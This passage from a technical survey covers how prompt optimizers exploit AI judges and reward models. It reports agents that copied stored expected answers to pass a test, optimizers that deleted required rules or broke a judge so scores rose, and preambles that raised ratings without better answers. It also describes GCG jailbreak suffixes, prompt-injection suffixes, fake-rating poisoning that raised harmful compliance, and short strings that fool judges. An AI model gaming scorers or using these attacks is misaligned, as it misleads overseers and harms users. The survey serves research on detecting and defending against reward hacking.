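Ordinary tuning is unlikely to produce a prompt this misleading, because Khashabi and colleagues deliberately pulled the vectors towards a chosen text. But a dishonest developer could do the same. The researchers imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt discriminates against a minority, and the company reassures customers by showing them the harmless words nearest to its vectors.

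### Asking a model what a soft prompt does

A language model can sometimes describe its own soft prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) ran a model on a soft prompt and copied the resulting internal vectors into a second run. The second run gave the model descriptions of several other tasks and had it write the next one. The model often named the right task and all of its labels, and its descriptions were more accurate for soft prompts that worked better.

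The method also revealed shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues tuned soft prompts on a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which certain words give away the answer. They then asked the model which features it used. When its reply contained one of these words, it tended to predict the associated answer too often; otherwise, its predictions were unbiased on average. However, the researchers already had a list of suspicious words, which a developer looking for an unknown exploit would lack.

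In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into written instructions. They tested the translations by using them as prompts on new tasks. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, the soft prompts scored 0.70 and the translations scored 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' score. Ramati and colleagues' method reached 13%.

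The translations did nearly as well as instructions written by people, so most of the gap comes from what a task description leaves out. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to report what a task is, not how the soft prompt solves it. This seriously limits its use for finding exploits. If a soft prompt won a judge's approval by making the model flatter users, the translation might still be "answer the user's question", which describes the task accurately but omits the flattery.

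A translation can also be fluent but wrong. Given a soft prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale, the translator produced an instruction to sort messages into invitations, requests for retweets and other information.

### Searching one token at a time

Token search produces text from the start. Its usual aim is to find the sequence of tokens x that makes a chosen output t as likely as possible:

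$$\min_{x}\ -\log p(t\mid x)$$

Because tokens can't change gradually, the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to find token swaps worth trying. For each position in the prompt, the gradient roughly predicts how much each possible replacement would help. GCG then tests a sample of the promising swaps by running the model, keeps the best one and repeats.

Nothing in this objective rewards grammar or sense, and nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so the search usually returns gibberish.

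Token search can also find prompts for ordinary tasks. *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) tested prompts for sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics with GPT-2 Large. GCG's prompts reached 67.0% accuracy. A method that moved vectors by gradient descent and rounded them to the nearest tokens after every step reached 46.9%. This fits Khashabi and colleagues' finding that the nearest token leaves out important information. Wang and colleagues' method reached 70.8%. It keeps a probability for every token at each position, so it can build on gradients from earlier steps.

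Attackers use the same search to find adversarial suffixes, which make a model produce text it would normally refuse to write. Zou and colleagues introduced GCG for this purpose in 2023, and their suffixes worked on open models and on ChatGPT and GPT-4. A suffix often works on more than the request it was made for. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes for a small Google model, each optimized for a single harmful request. Most also worked on other requests, but the threshold for counting this was low, at 2% of those tested. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that success varies with the model, the request and the suffix.

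Suffixes now transfer poorly to models from other companies. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports tests of suffixes optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make AI agents follow an attacker's planted instructions. Of the attacks that worked on that model, roughly 25% to 36% also worked on other Qwen models, but fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes designed to work across many tasks.

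These figures matter to outsiders, who can't compute gradients for a closed model and have to optimize prompts on another model. A developer optimizing prompts for their own model has the gradients, so weak transfer doesn't stop the search from finding an exploit.

### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Some gibberish prompts do the same job as a normal instruction. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna, a small open chatbot, write 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they then used GCG to search for a prompt that made its responses as likely as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence between the original prompt's outputs and the new prompt's. For comparison, they had GPT-4 guess each instruction from its responses.

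When the original instruction was to describe how stars form, GPT-4 guessed a question about what leads to new stars. This guess had a KL divergence of 16.3 from the original, while a garbled string containing "stars" and several broken words had a divergence of 4.4. When the search started from GPT-4's guesses, it improved on them for 92% of the instructions.

The garbled prompts sometimes preserve details that GPT-4 missed. One instruction was to give two ways to aerate soil, and GPT-4's guess left out the number. The optimized string includes "aerate soil" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

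Many of these prompts also work on other models. GPT-4 gave its top rating to the responses to 71 of the 100 prompts on Vicuna itself, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. These prompts probably transfer better than the Qwen suffixes because they contain words related to the topic and ask for things that any chatbot will provide.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested more directly whether models find meaning in such text. They started with a passage, shuffled its words and inserted symbols. A token search then looked for a string that two small models could translate back into the original. Five other models answered questions about the passage after reading one of the three versions:

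| Version of the passage | Correct answers about invented facts | Correct answers to arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with symbols added | 54% | 27% |
| Optimized but unreadable | 80% | 54% |

The search recovered much of the meaning that shuffling had destroyed, in a form that models outside the search could use. Duan and colleagues conclude that models ignore the noise and work out the meaning from the relevant words. However, their search rewarded strings that models could translate. A string optimized for a scorer's approval doesn't have to be translatable, so it needn't mean anything.

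Even gibberish found without this requirement is partly intelligible. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token prompts that made an open model continue with a particular sentence. They could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were keywords that only words of similar meaning could replace, and some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. The last token mattered most and often led naturally into the output.

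The researchers also marked which tokens looked important. Those tokens typically had only two workable substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the guesses were informative. But the researchers could see the output while marking them, whereas someone checking a prompt for an unknown exploit wouldn't know which output to look for.

A model may also process a garbled prompt differently from a readable one. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-made prompts activate different units throughout the network than human-written prompts do. Two prompts can therefore produce similar answers even though the model processes them differently.

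### Filters that flag improbable text

Gibberish is easy to detect automatically. A common filter uses a language model to calculate a prompt's perplexity, which measures how improbable its tokens are on average:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A text's perplexity is 20 if each token has a probability of 1 in 20 given the ones before it, and 10,000 if each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most pairs of neighbouring tokens in their gibberish prompts never occurred in the model's training text, which suggests why a perplexity filter should work.

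A filter that averages over a whole prompt can miss a short stretch of gibberish. If 20 of the improbable tokens follow 500 of the ordinary ones, the overall perplexity rises only from 20 to about 25. Checking the text in short sections avoids this, but unusual names and code may then set off false alarms.

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, so a text with low perplexity can still make a model fail. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for three-word phrases that make a classifier misjudge film reviews. They allowed only common grammatical patterns and penalized high perplexity, and the phrases they found looked like natural English. Putting one of these phrases in front of positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91% to as low as 4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 89% to 12%.

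Some of that effect is reasonable, because the phrases were strongly emotional and a harsh insult makes a review more negative. Putting "bad" three times in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy on them to 38%. The experiment is better evidence that a search can find phrases that pass a fluency check than that ordinary words have hidden effects.

When Melamed and colleagues penalized improbable text, their prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the original instruction less closely in 70% of cases. The more fluent prompts still beat GPT-4's guesses 81% of the time. A perplexity limit therefore removes some effective prompts and leaves many others. It can't be applied directly to soft prompts, which contain no tokens. Applying it to their nearest words would still let through Khashabi and colleagues' disguised ones.

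### Training a model to write prompts

Reinforcement learning can produce fluent prompts without a perplexity penalty if a language model writes the prompts. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Qwen model to write system prompts for a frozen copy, which used them to answer questions. The writer's reward was the share of correct answers.

On a test of following precise instructions, this raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, about the same as GEPA. On competition mathematics, training on all 30 questions had almost no effect. With one answer per question, the score of a prompt that leads to correct answers half the time will vary by about nine percentage points by chance, which can hide real differences between prompts. Different prompts also worked better on different questions, so their effects partly cancelled out. Gao and colleagues then trained on just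 two questions for which the choice of prompt mattered a lot, and accuracy on a later year's competition rose from 47.0% to 54.0%.

The winning prompt was in plain English. It told the model to write out its raw thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, as if it were a person thinking aloud. The researchers had asked the writer for a prompt that would make the model "think and reason like a human", so the central idea and the ordinary language were there from the start.

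Further training might not keep the prompts readable. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward kept the writer close to normal English. They suggest that the cleaner signal from two questions let the writer move further from its starting point. Zhang, Huo and colleagues also trained their attacking model without a KL penalty, and it ended up writing gibberish. The writer could do the same if it happened to try gibberish prompts and they earned more reward than English ones.

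### What a harmless-looking prompt tells a reader

Token search and GEPA both produce text, but only GEPA reliably produces sentences. Readability therefore comes mainly from having a language model propose the changes. This supports Biddulph and Carroll's claim for the kind of search they used, but not for every method that outputs text. The support could weaken if developers train the optimizer with reinforcement learning, as Biddulph and Carroll suggest.

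Even a clear prompt may work for a reason the reader wouldn't expect. One partial test is to have another model paraphrase it. If the high score disappears, the original depended on its exact wording, and reading it was a poor guide to its effect. If the score survives, the effect probably comes from the prompt's meaning, which a person can judge. Melamed and colleagues mention paraphrasing and perplexity filters as defences against malicious prompts.

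A clean-looking prompt is more reassuring when reviewers are more likely to spot an exploit. Suppose that one in five winning prompts contains an exploit, and that reviewers never object to a good prompt. If they recognize 80% of the exploits, a prompt that passes review still has about a 5% chance of containing one. If the search produces fluent text that hides its effect, and reviewers recognize only 10%, the chance is about 18%, barely below the original 20%.

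## Whether optimized prompts improve answers or only the judge's score

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a prompt still doesn't know whether it improves the answers. Checking that requires a measure of quality that wasn't used in the search, such as human ratings or a comparison with known answers. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimized a frozen model's instructions for a judge's score, then used both measures.

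### Training a model to write preambles

They trained a language model to write preambles, which are instructions that go in front of a user's question. A frozen model then answered the question, and a judge model rated the answer from 1 to 10. If x is the question, c the preamble, y the answer and s the judge's rating, the training looked for the preamble writer π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi(c\mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(y\mid c,x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

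Only the writer changes. The answering model keeps its weights θ₀, and the judge never receives the preamble.

For each question, the writer produced two preambles, c and c′, which led to ratings s and s′. Training then reduced the loss

$$\Big(s-s'-\beta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{\pi_0(c\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(c'\mid x)}{\pi_0(c'\mid x)}\Big]\Big)^2$$

where π₀ is the writer before training. On average, the loss is smallest when each preamble's original probability grows in proportion to exp(s/β), with s now standing for its average rating. This is exponential weighting again, applied to preambles instead of outputs. With β at 0.03, a preamble whose average rating is just 0.1 points higher than another's gains on it by a factor of 28, in theory. Alazraki and colleagues chose such a weak penalty because the preambles only had to influence the answers and didn't have to read well.

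They trained three combinations of models, each with Command R+, a large model from Cohere, as the judge. They tested them on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 160 open-ended questions in eight subjects. For comparison, they also tried five attacks that change the finished answer, for example by adding an invented book citation or a claim that most people like the answer.

| Preamble writer | Answering model | Rating without attack | Best of the five other attacks | Rating with preambles |
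|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.93 |
| Command R7B | Command R | 7.83 | 7.95 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

The preambles did best in every case, but the Llama model's gain was small (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.59). The team had tuned the training settings only on the first combination, which may be why it improved the most. Preambles also worked on models they weren't trained for. Preambles from the first writer raised Llama 3.1 70B to 8.21, almost as high as those from its own writer.

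### Higher ratings without better answers

Mathematics, where answers are easy to check, accounts for 60% of Command R7B's overall gain. The model's mathematics rating rose from 3.43 to 6.51, while its ratings for writing, humanities and extracting information hardly changed.

The answers were no more accurate with preambles. Across the three answering models, 45.9% of the mathematics and reasoning answers were correct without preambles and 44.2% with them. The judge still rated the answers with preambles higher, even though it had the correct answers to compare against. With preambles, the models tended to divide their working into paragraphs with clear headings, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect that this layout alone may explain the higher ratings.

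They also had experts rate Command R7B's answers in all eight subjects, without telling them which answers came from the attack. The average human rating was 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them, while the judge's average rose by 0.64. The experts labelled 118 of 240 answers "good" without preambles and 113 of 240 with them. The experts mostly agreed with one another, so careless rating probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Nobody rated the two larger models' answers, so it is unclear whether those improved in subjects without checkable answers.

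Three judges that were not used in the training also gave higher ratings to the answers written with preambles. The average rating rose from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o mini and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. These gains are between half and three quarters of the gain with the original judge. A developer who used any of the three to check the answers would have concluded that they really were better.

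Sixteen people who knew about the possible attacks then looked for signs of one. They marked 14% of the answers written with preambles as attacked, compared with 12% of ordinary answers, but caught at least 95% of the answers in each attack that added stock phrases. A perplexity filter, set at a threshold that flagged about 5% of ordinary answers, flagged 10% of those written with preambles and 96% of those that ended in an optimized phrase.

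The Command models' preambles were readable plans for structuring an answer, while the Llama model's repeated the same phrases and often weren't fluent. When the researchers trained a Llama writer without giving it an instruction or a question, its preambles turned into apparently meaningless characters, but the answers still scored 8.18. A model trained to write prompts can therefore drift away from plain language, which also seemed possible for the writer that Gao and colleagues trained on mathematics problems.

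The readable preambles would be hard to catch too. Advice to lay out an answer clearly looks harmless, so a reviewer would have little reason to delete it. The writer also produces a new preamble for each question, so there is no single prompt to inspect as there is with GEPA.

The judges in this study are older models, and layout may influence newer ones less. But the experiment shows that searching over a frozen model's input can raise a judge's score substantially while people see no improvement in the answers.

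### Instructions stricter than the task

Singhal and colleagues looked for signs of gaming in the prompts instead of the answers. Their optimizer, PrefPO, has a language model compare the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts themselves, and then rewrites the losing prompt. They tested PrefPO against TextGrad, an optimizer in which a language model criticizes a response and revises the prompt to fix the problems.

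The test used 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Some optimized prompts set stricter rules than the request did, to leave a margin for error. For a request that required at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts banned words that the request allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking and used a separate judge model to look for it.

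The judge flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2% of PrefPO's. The two methods did about equally well on the task itself, with 84.5% and 82.4% of requests passing every check in all 20 attempts. When the researchers told PrefPO to make only minimal changes, the share of flagged prompts fell to 31%, but only 75.7% of requests passed.

No person checked the judge's decisions, and it also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimizer had changed. If it wrongly flags acceptable optimized prompts at the same rate and catches every bad one, the true rates are about 84% and 28%. TextGrad's prompts were also 14.7 times as long as the originals on average, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO's, which gave the judge more text to flag.

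A stricter rule also differs from the exploit in the preamble study. An answer with 65 sentences does contain at least 50, so the checking program marks it correctly. Any harm would be to qualities the program ignores, such as whether the extra sentences are worth reading. The 85.8% figure therefore measures how often prompts narrowed the task, not how often the answers got worse.

### Failures in a working system

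*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an engineer's several months of running prompt optimizers on contract review and code assessment. In one case, an AI reviewer had to find problems in contracts and explain them, and a judge compared its explanations with ones that people had written. The optimizer added an instruction to the reviewer's prompt to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no more precise at finding problems.

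Wahi attributes the whole gain to vocabulary, but another example from the same work suggests that the starting figure was too low. The judge had failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the new wording may have helped some sound explanations pass along with weak ones. The percentages are rough because the compliance tests that used this kind of scoring had fewer than 20 cases each, and Wahi ran each test once.

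Other failures began outside the judge. In one case, a program converted reviewers' comments into labels by searching for specific text, and it marked a contract as acceptable when that text was missing. It mistakenly gave this label to a contract that lacked the required tax clauses. The AI reviewer correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge failed its report for contradicting the label. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A better judge would not have prevented this, because it would have graded against the same wrong label.

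In a third case, the optimizer rewrote a judge's instructions to make its 1-to-5 ratings of code better match a set of reference ratings. It replaced the scoring rules with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing ratings in the expected format, so the surrounding program filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the reference ratings were generally closer to 3 than to the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The system chose the broken prompt as the best one, and only a human reviewer caught the mistake.

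That last failure supports Biddulph and Carroll's case for readable prompts, since anyone who opened the prompt could see that the rules were gone. Someone comparing the old and new versions could also have spotted the deleted tax rules.

### Poisoned feedback

An attacker can also corrupt the feedback on purpose. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used TextGrad to optimize a system prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over 50 rounds, with harmful requests as the training data. They measured how often the model complied with other harmful requests and recorded the highest rate in any round. Taking the highest of 50 measurements exaggerates small increases in compliance, but the large increases are too big to be explained this way.

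| Feedback to the optimizer | Harmful compliance at the start | Highest rate during optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness score | 8% | 27% |
| Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Helpfulness score, with fake ratings in the requests | 7% | 30% |
| The same, with a warning about fake ratings | 7% | 15% |

Harmful requests alone did no damage when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimizer wrote a prompt that put safety first, probably because the preference model's helpfulness score already rewarded harmlessness. When the researchers switched to the same model's correctness score, compliance rose to 27%. This was almost as damaging as the attack with fake ratings, even though nobody had tampered with the feedback.

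The largest increase came from replacing the helpfulness score with a measure of harmfulness. The optimizer still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but it optimized for the score it was given. A second optimizer that works quite differently from TextGrad gave nearly the same result, with compliance reaching 53%.

The fake-rating attack requires no access to the scorer. The attacker adds fake ratings to the text of requests, with high ratings on those likely to produce harmful answers and low ratings on the rest. The optimizer treats these ratings as real feedback. When only 10% of the training requests contained fake ratings, compliance peaked at 18%.

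The defence marks the parts of a request that may contain fake ratings and tells the optimizer that they aren't genuine. This reduced the attack's effect without lowering the helpfulness score. The defence doesn't change the scorer, because the weakness is in how the optimizer reads its data.

These compromised prompts were easy to recognize. One told the model to be as helpful as possible regardless of legal, ethical or safety concerns. A developer who read the final prompt would have caught it, but a system that updates its prompt automatically might deploy it before anyone looked.

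### Inserted text and text a model would write

Several recent studies show that judges and preference models can give high scores to text that doesn't deserve them. In some of the attacks studied, a person or program inserts text into an answer. An input search can exploit the same weakness only if some input makes the frozen model write that text itself.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested inserting instructions into conference papers that AI reviewers had originally given low scores. The insertions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for 76.8% of these papers and GPT-4o mini's for 67.7%. Models in the GPT-5 family were much more resistant. A frozen model asked to write a paper would rarely include instructions to its reviewer, but an optimized prompt could tell it to.

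The gibberish that scored higher than GPT-5's answers is further from anything a model would normally write. Zhang, Huo and colleagues produced it with a fixed substitution that replaced every token of the attacking model's output with a different one before the preference model scored it. The attacking model started out writing normal sentences, which the substitution turned into nonsense. A frozen model without this step would be very unlikely to produce the same text. It could copy gibberish from its prompt, but the search would first have to find a prompt containing that gibberish.

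Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for more natural text that fools judges. Their targets were models that read a question, a response and the correct answer, and then decide "yes" or "no". If z stands for the model's raw score for each word, the decision depends on

$$F=z_{\text{no}}-z_{\text{yes}}$$

A response passes when F is below zero. The search took tokens that the judge predicted would come next in a solution, built strings of one to seven of them, and kept the strings that pushed F below zero. These strings were therefore far more probable than the gibberish that gradient-based searches produce.

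The researchers first used each string as the entire response. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions, and in 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the wrong responses could pass with at least one of the available strings. Some sets of strings contained hundreds, and the median string worked 30.3% of the time.

The strings were less effective when the researchers added them to a full but incorrect solution. Omni-Judge, which was built for checking answers, accepted 58.1% of these responses, a small Llama model accepted 27.5%, and the Qwen and Gemma models each accepted at most 23%. Two other specialized judges accepted none.

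One of the strings was an ordinary word of agreement. When the whole response was that word, the judge, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, accepted it in 50% to 87% of the cases it should have marked wrong. A prompt search could easily find this exploit, because a frozen chatbot will normally follow an instruction to reply with a particular word. A minimum answer length would block it.

The preambles led to a different kind of exploit, in which the frozen model wrote complete, fluent answers with nothing added afterwards. This is why the people and the perplexity filter missed the attack. Defences that search for suspicious strings don't address answers whose only unusual feature is a good layout.

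### Training judges to resist

Researchers can train a judge to reject misleading text, much as they train image classifiers to resist altered pixels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers that it should accept, and the rest were wrong answers and misleading strings the team had found, which it should reject.

A simple version of this training mostly taught Omni-Judge to recognize the strings it had seen. For those strings, the share of wrong responses that passed fell from 99.1% to zero, but for a separate set of strings found on other families of models, it went from 30.4% to 32.3%. Testing the judge only on the training strings would not have revealed that it still passed wrong responses with other strings.

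The result improved when the researchers sorted the strings into nine types and trained the judge on examples of every type. The share of wrong responses that passed with the unfamiliar strings fell to 10.0%. When they searched again and found 3,954 new strings, the share was 12.3%. Variety in the training examples therefore helped a great deal, but a search could still find errors in the hardened judge.

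They also used the Qwen judge as the reward for reinforcement learning, without giving the learning model any of the strings. With the original judge, five of ten runs on competition mathematics and three of ten on school mathematics collapsed into responses that the judge wrongly accepted. None of the 20 runs with the hardened judge collapsed. This is good evidence that hardening the judge removed errors that an optimizer finds on its own. But these runs optimized weights, and a prompt search might find different errors.

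Improving the judge's instructions is easier, but it didn't help much in Wahi's system. The code judge's scores were too high, including 4 out of 5 for a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded errors. It described the error handling as "defensive", so it had detected the code but misclassified its effect. Four rounds of clearer definitions, score limits and checking steps reduced the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings from 46.3% to 42.6%.

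Agreement then rose to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the scoring rules. A judge that scores first may then write reasons to justify that score. But there were only 54 codebases, so the final judge matched only three more reference ratings than the original. Also, 39 of the 54 reference ratings came from a model calibrated on human ratings. The result justifies trying the change but is weak evidence of how much it helps.

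Agreement on a typical sample is a poor guide to how a judge will hold up under optimization. Wahi points out, in a comparison of weights, samples and prompts, that an error can be too rare to affect the average and still dominate what a search finds.

### Second judges and ensembles

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts tuned for one judge also score well with another. Four models answered questions from Swiss law exams. Two judges, one fairly lenient and one stricter, scored the answers, and the paper reports the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

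Tuning a prompt for one of the two judges, lenient or strict, raised that judge's score by 2.8 to 6.7 points and the other judge's score by 1.0 to 12.1 points. For three of the four models, tuning with the lenient judge raised the strict judge's score more than tuning with the strict judge did. For the largest Qwen model, the strict judge's score rose 12.1 points after tuning with the lenient judge and 6.0 points after tuning with the strict one.

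A search that only exploited one judge's quirks should have had the opposite result. The prompts may explain the result. The strict judge's feedback led the optimizer to write narrow instructions about particular laws and even an invented legal framework, while the lenient judge's feedback led to general advice about structuring an answer. That advice may have improved the legal reasoning, or it may have produced a layout that both judges like. All of these figures are judges' scores, so they can't show which explanation is right. In the preamble study, four judges agreed on an improvement that human experts didn't see.

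Elganayni and colleagues also tuned one model's prompt for an ensemble that gives each answer the lowest of three judges' scores. In principle, this makes exploits harder because an answer scores well only if all three judges rate it highly. The ensemble's score rose by only 0.8 points, from 45.2 to 45.9, with a standard error of about half a point on each figure. The same prompt raised the lenient judge's score by 1.0 point and lowered the strict judge's by 0.8.

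The small gain could mean that the ensemble blocked exploits, or that the lowest score gave the optimizer too little guidance to find real improvements. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the answers' legal quality. The experiment also covered just one model.

An ensemble of judges helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.1% of bad answers, but if they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Even if the mistakes are independent, a search that tries 1,000 bad answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one that all three accept. Wahi warns that a panel can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases.

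### Held-out cases and impossible questions

Withholding some test cases from the optimizer addresses a different problem by showing whether a prompt works only on the cases that shaped it. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases that the optimizer could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 that were withheld. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence of general improvement. However, 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and repeating an unchanged test sometimes changed the result by one case.

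Adding more held-out cases would not remove the judge's errors if the same judge scored them. A prompt that makes every explanation include terms the judge rewards should raise the pass rate on new cases about as much as on old ones. Held-out cases can reveal that a prompt has memorized particular answers, but detecting a bias that affects every case requires a different scorer, preferably human experts.

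Wahi also recommends adding a case that no honest system can pass. The idea came by accident from one of 47 contract cases, which listed a full stop as a fatal legal violation. In early tests, AI agents with file access found stored results containing the expected answers, copied them and passed all 47 cases. Without file access, the same system passed 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the leak because it included the impossible case.

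An impossible case can detect copied answers even if nobody knows how the system got them. It is much less useful against the exploits that prompt searches found here, because they didn't raise scores enough to look suspicious. The fixed passage of legal terms raised the pass rate to 80.0%, and clearer layout raised Command R7B's rating to 7.93 out of 10.

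## Whether input search exploits a scorer less than weight training does

Training a model to write preambles for a frozen answering model raised a judge's ratings without improving the answers. To find out whether freezing the answering model limited this exploitation, researchers would also have to train that model's weights against the same judge. A fair comparison needs the same base model, task and scorer for both methods, and a measure of quality that neither method optimized. It also needs a rule for when to stop, because either method may exploit the scorer more the longer it runs.

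### When to stop each method

The most direct way to compare the two methods is to stop both at the same score. If a judge gives both models 8 out of 10, and people give one 7 and the other 6, the judge overrates the second model more. But this works only for scores that both methods can reach, and in two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no GEPA prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did.

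Researchers can instead stop both methods at the same KL divergence from the base model. But some changes, such as always opening with "Hi" instead of "Hello", increase the divergence without affecting the score. A method that makes many such changes will seem to exploit the scorer little at a given KL divergence.

Stopping both methods at equal compute shows what a developer with a fixed budget would get from each. But the more efficient method will reach a higher score, and it may exploit the scorer more for that reason alone. Compute can also be counted in more than one way. Both methods can use the same number of model responses, but weight training also has to calculate weight updates.

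### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a frozen model and keeps the one with the highest score. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" preference model to represent true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller preference models on these labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers for a smaller model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

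Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score. These formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Each method has its own α and β. In both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

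A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose α is 1 for both methods, and β is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 with a gain of 1.25, and reinforcement learning peaks at about 20 with a gain of 1.79. At a divergence of 25, best-of-n has no gain left, while reinforcement learning is still close to its peak. But best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach that divergence.

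In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score and to damage it, so reinforcement learning looks safer at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, partly because a model can change in ways unrelated to the score.

The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller preference model. Early in optimization, reinforcement learning needed a higher score from that model than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, so it was exploiting the model more. But its gold score eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

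A KL penalty didn't help reinforcement learning in these experiments. It raised the smaller model's score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. It affected the gold score like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Improving the scorer with more preference data was more useful, because both methods then reached higher gold scores and exploited the scorer less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data.

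*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate preference model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The difference in shape between the two curves may therefore be weak evidence of whether the weights were frozen.

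Best-of-n is also an unusually simple input search. It starts from scratch on every question, so its curve may not hold for a prompt optimizer or for gradient descent on noise.

### Optimized noise and fine-tuned generators

Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*. They trained a small network to turn random noise into noise that leads a frozen generator to higher-scoring outputs, then compared it with methods that fine-tune the generator's weights for the same score. All the generators needed only one to five steps.

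In theory, the two approaches aim for exactly the same outputs. Let q₀(z) be the probability of noise vector z, and G(z) the output that the generator makes from it. The network tries to produce noise with the distribution

$$q^*(z)=\frac{q_0(z)\,e^{s(G(z))/\beta}}{Z}$$

Every noise vector that leads to output y has its probability multiplied by the same factor, exp(s(y)/β)/Z, so the probability of y is multiplied by that factor too. This exponential weighting of the outputs is also the optimum for weight training with a KL penalty. If both methods reached it, they would exploit the scorer equally, so any difference between them must arise before they reach it.

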